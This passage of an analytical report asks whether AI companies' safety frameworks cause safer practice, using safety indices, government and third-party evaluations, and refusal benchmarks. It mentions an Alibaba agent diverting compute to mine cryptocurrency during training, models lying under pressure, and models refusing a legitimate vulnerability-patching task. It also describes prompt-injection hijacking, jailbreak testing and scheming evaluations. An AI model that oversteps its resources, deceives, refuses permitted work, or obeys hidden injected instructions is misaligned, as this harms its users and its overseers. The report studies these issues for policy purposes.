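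The incidents are even harder to compare. xAI got an F largely because of Grok's image generator, which researchers estimate made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over suicides that families link to chatbots. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The incidents listed for companies without a framework are mostly of a different kind. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records open to anyone, hackers stole source code from Mistral, and an experimental Alibaba agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training.

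The index does not divide incidents by the number of users or conversations, so it can't show whether adopters' products cause more harm per use than other companies' products. A chatbot with more users will be involved in more tragedies, and families in the United States can sue and attract press coverage.

The institute also warns that the domain misses a great deal, including effects on education, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and people's growing dependence on AI for thinking. It recommends treating benchmark results as a floor. A more basic problem for a study of frameworks is that they mostly concern severe events such as a biological attack, while the incidents in this domain mostly involve self-harm, sexual images, privacy and war. A framework could therefore do exactly what its developer intended without changing the company's grade for Current Harms.

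### The White House commitments

An earlier set of promises allows a comparison across more companies. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own publications through 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

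The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies all scored at least 60%, and they were the six in the sample that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

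Every company in the study had signed, so there is no comparison group. The scores rank the signatories but can't be used to tell whether signing changed what any of them did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions, partly to clarify what they would have done without the commitments. Early signatories scored higher, but this doesn't establish that signing had an effect, because they also had longer to act and may have been the most motivated to begin with.

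At the end of 2024, only three of the six highest-scoring companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had published a safety framework. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had not, yet they already scored above every company outside the Forum. They may have been preparing for the Seoul deadline, but companies did not need a published framework to score highly. Being a large company at the frontier of AI seems to have predicted the scores at least as well as having a published framework did.

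Like the index, the study depends on what companies disclose. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a company has good reasons not to reveal how it protects its weights. A zero for weight security might therefore reflect poor security or a choice not to disclose. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them.

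### How outsiders test the models

Two organisations have tested models from several developers without frameworks, which avoids relying on what the companies publish.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a model that Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Its capability makes it a better test case than most models from developers without safety frameworks.

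CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and with two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. None of the three Chinese developers had a published framework at the time, but the only American companies included were the two with the highest-scoring frameworks. The contrast might have looked quite different if CAISI had included Grok and Gemini in its safeguard tests.

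The setup also favoured the American models. CAISI tested them as the public uses them, with their developers' filters in place. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. This reflects the risk realistically, because a criminal can download the models and do the same, but it is weaker evidence of how careful the developers are with their own services. CAISI notes that results through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might differ, and that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether. Open weights therefore confound any comparison of this kind.

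Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a broader monitoring platform that follows models from 15 developers in four areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, and loss of control (models escaping human direction). It gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and tracks an overall Risk Index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports results by developer from the third quarter of 2025, so they describe models that companies have since replaced.

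Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards that were adequate for 2025 models may no longer be enough.

### Where the results follow framework status

Having a safety framework best predicts how a model behaves in biology. One of the Center for AI Safety's six tests uses expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. Lower scores are better on the index, so each figure must be a measure of how many questions the model answered.

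| Model | Framework? | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 42.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | Yes | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 99.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 98.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | No | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 100% |
| Mistral Large | No | 100% |

The four models from companies without a safety framework each refused less than 2% of the questions. Three of the four models from companies with a framework refused far more, including Grok, despite xAI's poor grades elsewhere. The exception was Gemini, even though Google DeepMind's framework covers biological weapons. On average, models from companies with a framework answered 67% of the questions, compared with 99% for the other group.

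CAISI found the same pattern with a separate set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though it answered fewer than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show how weak the safeguards were, but not how dangerous the answers would be.

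Open-weight models also scored notably lower than closed ones on biology in Concordia's monitoring, the only one of its four areas where the two differed much. But safeguards were poor across the industry. In one of Concordia's tests, only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

Frameworks should produce this sort of difference if they work, since many of them cover biological weapons. The groups look much more alike on honesty, which most frameworks barely cover. When testers pressured models to lie, GLM 5.1 lied in 16% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17%, while Gemini lied in 54% and Grok in 48%. This pattern is consistent with frameworks having a real effect on the risks they name, but companies that already worried about biological weapons could have produced it without a framework.

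### Where they do not

GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking appear to respond more to the wording of a request than to the danger of the work. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It usually kept refusing even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating any bad intent.

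GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system devised new ones, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all lacked a framework, so having one can't explain why Z.ai's model did better than the other two.

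Adopters also differed in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods and scored each model's resistance out of 100. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. Both also kept a low Risk Index in all four areas over the year, while Grok's rose sharply for loss of control. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not published frameworks, became riskier in hacking, biology and chemistry and then safer. Outside biology, open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones on average, although the most capable models were mostly closed.

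Newer tests suggest that this split among adopters has lasted. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Google DeepMind's next generation looks stronger but still trails OpenAI's. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, maintained by the AI security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026.

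All four of these developers have a framework, so a yes-or-no comparison can't explain the differences between them. The strength of their frameworks explains them better. The five adopters in the AI Safety Index rank in the same order there as in the framework ratings by Stelling and colleagues, except that Meta and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks are rated only one point apart, swap places.

That looks like a dose-response relationship, in which more treatment goes with more effect. Part of it comes from shared measurement, because the index takes its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked. But the pattern is similar for Current Harms alone, where the five companies received a B−, C, D−, C and F. The pattern is weaker at the bottom of the scale, where Z.ai and Alibaba, whose frameworks would score zero, did better than xAI both overall and on Current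 Harms. With only five adopters, the pattern also depends largely on Anthropic and OpenAI at one end and xAI at the other, and those companies differ in much more than the quality of their frameworks.

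## Would the adopters have been safer anyway?

Much of the adopters' safety advantage would probably have existed without frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back a model over safety fears before they had a framework, and DeepMind's researchers were already working on tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies that were about to publish a framework also scored well above companies that never published one. Frameworks may still have an effect, but it is probably much smaller than the raw gap between adopters and non-adopters.

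### Splitting the gap in two

Let D be 1 for a developer that has a safety framework and 0 for one that doesn't. Let Y₁ be the developer's safety practice if it has a framework, on whatever scale a study uses, and Y₀ its practice if it has none. Researchers see only Y₁ for adopters and only Y₀ for non-adopters. E[ ] stands for an average and the vertical bar means "among", so E[Y₀ | D=1] is the average practice that adopters would have shown without their frameworks. The observed gap then splits as follows:

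E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The first term on the right is the effect of frameworks on the developers that adopted them. The term in round brackets is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if no one had a framework. The right side is just the left side with E[Y₀ | D=1] subtracted and added back, so the equation holds for any data and any reason companies had for adopting.

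In an invented example, safety practice is scored from 0 to 10. Adopters score 8 with their frameworks and would score 7 without them, while non-adopters score 3. The 5-point gap combines the frameworks' effect (8 − 7 = 1) and selection bias (7 − 3 = 4). Anyone who took the whole gap for the effect would estimate it at five times its true size.

If the adopters would instead have scored 4 without frameworks, the effect becomes 4 and the bias 1, but the gap is still 5. A researcher would record the same scores in both cases, and could tell them apart only with evidence about what adopters would have done without frameworks, not by scoring the companies more accurately.

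The equation also leaves out the effect a framework would have on developers that have avoided one, which a legislator would want to know. If a framework would raise the hypothetical non-adopters from 3 to 6, requiring one would achieve three times as much as the first example suggests, but it would achieve nothing if they wrote the document and carried on as before.

Selection bias can also be negative. A company with a poor record might publish a framework to repair its reputation, and the gap between adopters and non-adopters would then understate the framework's effect. This may be true of some late adopters, since xAI has a framework but weak safety practice. For the early adopters, the evidence suggests that the gap overstates the effect.

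### What the early adopters did before they had frameworks

In late 2020, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned along with six senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. Fortune reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei himself puts more weight on trust. He had led the GPT-3 project, but according to The Decoder, he found that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and he came to doubt their sincerity. Business Today (2026) quotes him giving much the same reason in June 2026.

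People who give up senior jobs over how a company makes release decisions will probably make them differently at their own company, with or without a written policy. Anthropic's first big decision supports this. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that Amodei kept testing it internally instead of releasing it because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic published its framework more than a year after Amodei's decision, so the framework can't have caused it.

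A safety-minded company doesn't always hold back. By March 2024, with its framework in place, Anthropic had released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable publicly available model. Critics told Perrigo that building such models adds to the competitive pressure that Amodei had wanted to avoid.

OpenAI's record goes back further. In 2019, more than four years before its *Preparedness Framework*, it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, as Axios recalls in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Some of the credit may belong to individuals rather than to the company, since Amodei was at OpenAI at the time. But OpenAI kept testing its models after he left. More than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, nine months before the framework appeared.

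DeepMind had employed researchers on the long-term safety of AI since the mid-2010s. In May 2023, a year before the company published its framework, some of them and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide on training and release. Safety frameworks require roughly the same thing. Researchers who design such tests are likely to run them even if no policy requires it.

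The early adopters also had personal ties to the people who proposed frameworks. METR, which introduced the idea, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on safety at OpenAI. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before anyone had published a framework. Several of Anthropic's first employees and funders also had links to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Such ties make a company more likely to hear about frameworks and think well of them. They also improve a company's safety practices directly, because testing by METR is one of those practices.

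A commercial motive could have similar effects. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money". Amodei told Fortune that businesses value trust and reliability. A developer that sells mainly to large companies therefore has a commercial reason both to publish a framework and to make its models hard to misuse. A study that fully controlled for the founders' beliefs would still miss this confounder.

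### Scores from just before adoption

Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories of the White House commitments, which gives a rare view of companies shortly before they adopted a safety framework. Three had a framework at the study's cut-off, and five more published one within the next seven weeks. The average scores by framework status are below.

| Companies | Safety framework | Average score |
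|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Before the end of 2024 | 80% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Cohere | In February 2025 | 60% |
| IBM, Salesforce, Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI, Apple | None known | Just under 40% |

No company in the lower two rows had a published framework at the time, but those that later adopted one were already about 20 points ahead of the rest. That is about half of the 40-point gap between the top and bottom rows.

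If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were naturally at least as careful as the five companies that followed them, they would have scored 60% or more without frameworks, so their frameworks would account for at most about 20 points. The gap shrinks to 11 points when they are compared with Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which also build large models, belong to the same industry safety group, and averaged 69% without frameworks.

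These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Most of the five future adopters had signed in Seoul, so some of their lead may be an early effect of drafting a framework. But Wang and colleagues accepted safety frameworks as evidence when awarding points, which favoured the three companies that had one.

The bottom row also includes companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, which are not known mainly for building frontier models. Their low scores still add to selection bias, because these companies would have scored low even if frameworks did not exist. But the scores reflect the companies' line of business more than their attitude to safety.

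The order in which companies signed the commitments fits the same pattern. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The first group had only two more months than the second, and both groups had over 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. One exception is Inflection, which signed in July but scored 36.7%.

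### When the practice comes before the policy

That suggestion raises the problem of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A company that already tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons can promise to do so with almost no extra work, while one that doesn't would have to hire biologists, build the tests and accept delays. Even if founders' beliefs played no part, the companies with the best practices would find a framework easiest to adopt and would tend to adopt one first.

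Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer, tested its first model, Inkling, before releasing it on 15 July 2026. Two weeks later, the company explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* and promised a more detailed framework "as we learn from Inkling and future models". If that framework lists the tests already run on Inkling, a later study could easily credit the framework for them.

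Reverse causation can also work through revisions to a framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company cited competition. If a company rewrites its framework whenever it no longer intends to follow it, an auditor would always find the company in compliance, even if the framework had never stopped it from doing anything.

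The timing of changes helps to show whether a framework changed a company's practices or only recorded them. If it only recorded them, they should look the same just before and just after it appears. New practices should follow a framework that has an effect, especially practices the company had shown no sign of before. Routine model testing is therefore weak evidence that frameworks changed the early adopters, since they already did it. A fixed deadline for repeating the tests, or a regular outside review of whether the company followed its own rules, would be stronger evidence if nothing like it existed beforehand.

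### How a framework could keep a culture alive

Supporters of frameworks can accept all of this history and still think that frameworks matter. In their view, a policy is one way to make a culture last. When Anthropic describes its framework as a "forcing function", it assumes that its staff already want to do the safety work. Amodei argued more broadly to Perrigo that by publicly limiting itself, Anthropic could press its competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

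Good intentions seem to need some protection. The State of AI relays an interview with a former Anthropic employee who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety. He described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. A written commitment might help here, because breaking it in public is harder than letting an unwritten habit lapse.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted it would be enough. He told Perrigo in 2024 that such policies were not a bad thing but "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" unless governments backed them with regulation. Later events mostly support him. Anthropic's original pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too.

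These retreats weaken the case for frameworks but don't settle it. The relevant comparison is with an equally careful company that never wrote its intentions down, and that company may have abandoned them sooner. Nobody outside would have noticed, because there would have been no text to revise. A simple count of broken promises is therefore unfair to companies that made promises.

A second argument is that a framework gives particular people the authority to slow a release. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 include some form of oversight. A safety team has more power over a release if it has to approve it than if it can only object. But the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. As long as executives make the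 final decision, much of what the framework protects could be undone if they are replaced or change their minds.

Third, a framework gives staff and outsiders a text to cite. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticises xAI for releasing a coding model that scored 71.9% on a test of dishonesty, above the limit of about 50% in xAI's framework. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The critics did not stop the release, but xAI had to give a reason that others could judge. A non-adopter that released the same model would not have had to explain why it exceeded its own limit. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the text can now also matter to regulators.

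The third argument has the best evidence, but that evidence is more about public accountability than safer models. Evidence for the first two would have to come from inside the companies, such as records showing that a framework changed the decision about a disputed release.

### Why controlling for culture can hide the effect

If culture is the main confounder, researchers could control for it by comparing adopters only with non-adopters whose culture is equally strong. This can give a badly wrong result if frameworks work by preserving culture.

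In another invented example, two developers start with a safety culture of 6 out of 10. Commercial pressure will lower it by 2 points unless a framework prevents this. Safety practice equals culture, plus 1 point for a developer with a framework because of the extra tests it requires. Developer A adopts a framework, keeps its culture at 6 and scores 7 on practice. Developer B doesn't adopt one, so its culture falls to 4 and it scores 4 on practice. Because they started the same, the framework's true effect is 7 − 4 = 3.

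A researcher who later controls for current culture would match A with developer C instead of B. C has no framework, a culture of 6 and therefore a practice score of 6, so the estimated effect would be 7 − 6 = 1. Controlling for culture removes the other 2 points, which are what the framework added by protecting A's culture. C is also a poor stand-in for what A would have become without a framework, because C must have started with a culture of 8 to have 6 after losing 2 points.

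A company's safety framework can affect measures of its safety culture. The size and commitment of its safety staff would be a natural measure, but people join Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and its framework is part of that reputation. If the framework attracted some of the staff, controlling for the number of staff hides part of the framework's effect.

The better approach is to measure culture before adoption. For Anthropic, that means before September 2023, using evidence such as how many employees worked on safety, what research they had published and whether the company had ever delayed a release. There isn't much evidence, because Anthropic was less than three years old and had released its first model to the public only that year. For companies that signed in Seoul, the measurement should also come before May 2024, when they promised to write a framework. Even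 then, a researcher could only approximate whether a company's leaders were sincere, which is the concern that Amodei says drove him out of OpenAI.

### A careful firm without a framework

Culture is hard to separate from policy because the two usually occur together. Anthropic has a safety-minded culture and one of the strongest frameworks. Mistral has no framework, and the Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks. A careful developer without a framework would be a more informative case, as would an indifferent developer with a strong one.

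Thinking Machines comes closest to the first. It calls its July 2026 post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard", and the post leaves open what evidence should allow a wider release and what should stop one. Yet the company's preparations for Inkling would have looked normal at an adopter. Its staff tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of hacking, and whether it could put that knowledge to use. Four outside organisations tested it before release:

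- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines also retrained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. It ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on those versions and found that they were still comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

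None of the four companies in the AI Safety Index that lack a framework named an outside tester for its flagship model, so Thinking Machines looks much more like an adopter on this measure. Its model also looks much more like an adopter's. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares models on FORTRESS, a benchmark that includes adversarial requests for dangerous help and on which higher scores are better.

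| Model | Framework in July 2026? | FORTRESS, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% |
| Inkling | No | 78.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Yes | 77.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | No | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.0% |

Inkling did better than every other model from a developer without a framework, and better than two from developers with one. A safety-minded firm can therefore do quite well without a framework (a high Y₀ in the equation), as selection bias requires.

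But the comparison has limits. Inkling was well behind the best models, and its model card describes it as "materially below frontier capabilities" on loss of control. Thinking Machines never had to choose between its values and a launch, which is when a framework is supposed to matter most. It also judged Inkling by whether it would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download. That standard permits more risk whenever another developer releases a more dangerous model. A framework with fixed thresholds would not allow this, although not every framework has them.

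Thinking Machines seems to differ most from the adopters in how much it discloses. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the company's model card is much shorter than he has come to expect from American AI companies. This fits the idea that frameworks change what companies publish more than what they test, but a young company might write a short report for its first model even if it had a framework.

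Thinking Machines also doesn't show what would have happened if no developer had a framework, because some of its good practice may have begun at companies that have one. Murati came from OpenAI, and the company credits OpenAI with the method it used to retrain Inkling for worst-case tests.

Safe Superintelligence looks like an even better case at first. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, and it has no known safety framework. On its website, the company promises to make AI more capable as quickly as it can without ever letting safety fall behind (quoted in Fortune, 2025). California's law doesn't appear to require it to publish a framework. According to Brookings, that requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Safe Superintelligence had no revenue when it raised $2 billion in 2025.

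But there is almost nothing to compare. In its first two years, the company published no research, and its website offered little beyond a short mission statement and a job application link, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The company may test its models more carefully than anyone else, or hardly at all, so a low score for publishing nothing could mistake secrecy for carelessness, while a high score would rely on the company's own account of its mission.

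The company may become more useful to researchers if it starts releasing models. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that the company had raised $7 billion and that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. If the company tested its first releases thoroughly despite that pressure, that would be evidence that a strong culture can last without a framework.

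### An indifferent firm with a strong framework

The opposite case, a company with a strong framework but little interest in safety, is harder to find. xAI has a framework, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at only 16%, and the institute says no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. Poor practice at xAI could mean that frameworks don't change indifferent companies, or only that weak frameworks don't.

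Regulation may not produce the missing case either. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to have a framework whether or not they want one, which removes some of the self-selection. But it lets them define their own thresholds, so a company indifferent to safety can comply with an undemanding framework.

G42, the developer from the United Arab Emirates, may be the best candidate for an adopter that would not have been as safe without its framework. SaferAI helped write the framework, which had the third-highest score, so the text may reflect SaferAI's standards more than G42's own habits. G42 chose to ask for help, which suggests some concern for safety. But if its safety practice turned out to be as strong as its framework, selection would be a less convincing explanation for G42 than for Anthropic. We can't check this on the main scorecard, the AI Safety Index, because it does not cover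 G42.

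## Are Chinese developers and Mistral a fair comparison group?

Chinese developers and Mistral are only partly a fair comparison group. All twelve developers that had published a safety framework before December 2026 are based outside China, while three of the four companies without one in the AI Safety Index are Chinese. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from frameworks or from anything else that sets Chinese developers apart. Chinese developers answer to different regulators, often release open weights, mostly trail the most capable models, and report their safety work through different channels. Some of these differences exaggerate the apparent effect of frameworks and others hide it. Mistral offers only a limited check because it is the only non-Chinese company in the index without a published framework.

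### What Chinese law already requires

China regulates AI services before they reach the public. According to a summary of the national rules that the Future of Life Institute prepared for its reviewers, companies must register their algorithms, carry out a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content, keep records of where their training data came from, and make their models refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of a licence. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules.

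These rules mostly leave out the risks that safety frameworks address. According to the institute, no binding national rule explicitly covers severe risks from frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but it requires developers to test only for help with cyberattacks. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, has issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. They don't explicitly address frontier risks either, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

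The closest official counterpart to a company framework is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which was published in September 2024 and updated a year later (MLex, *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls*, 2025). Version 2.0 called for regular safety testing, including for loss of control, and for safeguards on knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes that version as non-binding but thinks it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Concordia AI reported the release of version 3.0 in September 2026, two weeks after reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks.

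The pressure this guidance puts on developers is hard to gauge. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that gives direction through annual updates and has not rushed to issue new binding rules. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, an analyst said safety had risen on the government's agenda but officials were still undecided about it. By July, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases. The Future of Life Institute says even draft rules lead Chinese firms to adjust, so companies may respond to such signals early.

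If Chinese rules make developers more careful, comparing Chinese developers with adopters understates the effect of frameworks. Suppose a developer with no framework and no strict rules would score 3 out of 10 for safety practice, Chinese rules add 2 points, and a framework adds 3. Adopters outside China would score 6 and Chinese non-adopters 5. The 1-point gap would be a third of the framework's true effect, because the rules would have raised the comparison group's score.

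The size of this bias depends on the outcome being measured. Chinese law requires models to refuse some kinds of content, which may help explain why Alibaba and Z.ai came first on two general safety benchmarks. Their models still answered nearly all of the hazardous virology questions, a subject the binding rules don't cover. Regulation therefore biases comparisons of biological safeguards less than comparisons of general refusals.

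Regulation has the opposite effect on the gap in disclosure. A company that already files its assessments with a regulator has less reason to publish a safety framework, so counting public documents makes Chinese developers look less careful than they are. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese developers make few voluntary commitments. Its reviewers did not accept regulation as a full substitute, and described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

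### Weights that anyone can download

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral all release leading models with open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers, where they can filter requests, ban users and withdraw a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that in June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that nobody can cut off access in this way once the weights are public.

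Two developers could make the same promises and train their models to refuse the same requests, but still get different results if only one releases its model's weights. Users can retrain the open model to comply, and its developer can't see what they ask it. Most of the closed models belong to developers with safety frameworks, so comparing the two groups makes frameworks seem to affect model behavior more than they do.

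One remedy is to compare open models only with other open models. Mistral did this when it released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026. It measured how often five developers' open models refused malicious hacking requests, using prompts from three public test sets.

| Open-weight model | Published framework at the time? | Malicious hacking requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | No | 97% |
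| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | No | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | No | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Yes | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 51% |

Google's model, Gemma, refused less often than three models from developers without a published framework. Mistral produced these figures to promote its own model. Gemma also has only 31 billion parameters, compared with Large 4's trillion, so Google's framework may not have required strong safeguards for it. Even so, the adopters' advantage disappears in this comparison, where every model has open weights. Refusal rates among non-adopters range from 51% to 97%, a much wider spread than the gap between Gemma and most of the other models.

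Refusal rates also depend on which requests count as malicious. Mistral reports that a preview of Large 4 scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. A researcher could count those refusals as caution, but a security team trying to repair its software would consider them a fault.

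Comparing only open models can miss part of a framework's effect, because the framework may influence whether a developer releases the weights at all. DeepSeek's new policy restricts the release of weights. If the policy leads DeepSeek to keep a dangerous model closed, a study limited to open models would leave out the clearest case of the policy working. Researchers can compare open models to learn how well developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but they need a separate measure of what developers choose to release.

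### Models behind the frontier

A developer whose models fall short of the usual capability thresholds might skip expensive tests and protections whether or not it had a framework. Attributing those missing precautions to the lack of a framework therefore exaggerates the effect of frameworks.

Chinese developers and Mistral do lag behind Anthropic. Nolan reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents complete coding tasks, Mistral Large 4 scored 41% and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about the same, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

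If a study counts actual harm instead of precautions, the lag biases the comparison in the opposite direction. A weak model can't help an attacker much even if it answers every question, so a careless developer with a weak model may have no recorded harm. Non-adopters would then look safer than their practices justify, and the effect of frameworks would look smaller.

The lag also varies by risk. Mistral says the preview of Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a 35-challenge version, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both scores are close to the maximum, so they can't show which model would be more dangerous against a well-defended target. But Mistral's score makes it hard to argue that the model is too weak at hacking for Mistral to need a policy on that risk.

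A fairer comparison would match models by capability instead of by release date. For example, a researcher could compare what Z.ai did before releasing GLM-5.2 with what OpenAI did before releasing the similarly capable GPT-5.2. Z.ai would still have had six more months to learn from other companies' tests and mistakes, which might make it look more careful than a developer reaching that level first.

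### Safety work without a company framework

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They promised to red-team their models for severe threats, disclose the models' abilities and limits, and build organisations to keep them secure. Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the text was close to the Seoul commitments and sometimes identical.

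The Chinese commitments cover data protection in more detail than the Seoul commitments and include a clause on open-source projects. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, as most safety frameworks do. In the closest Chinese clause, companies commit to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which they could do without specifying what would stop a release.

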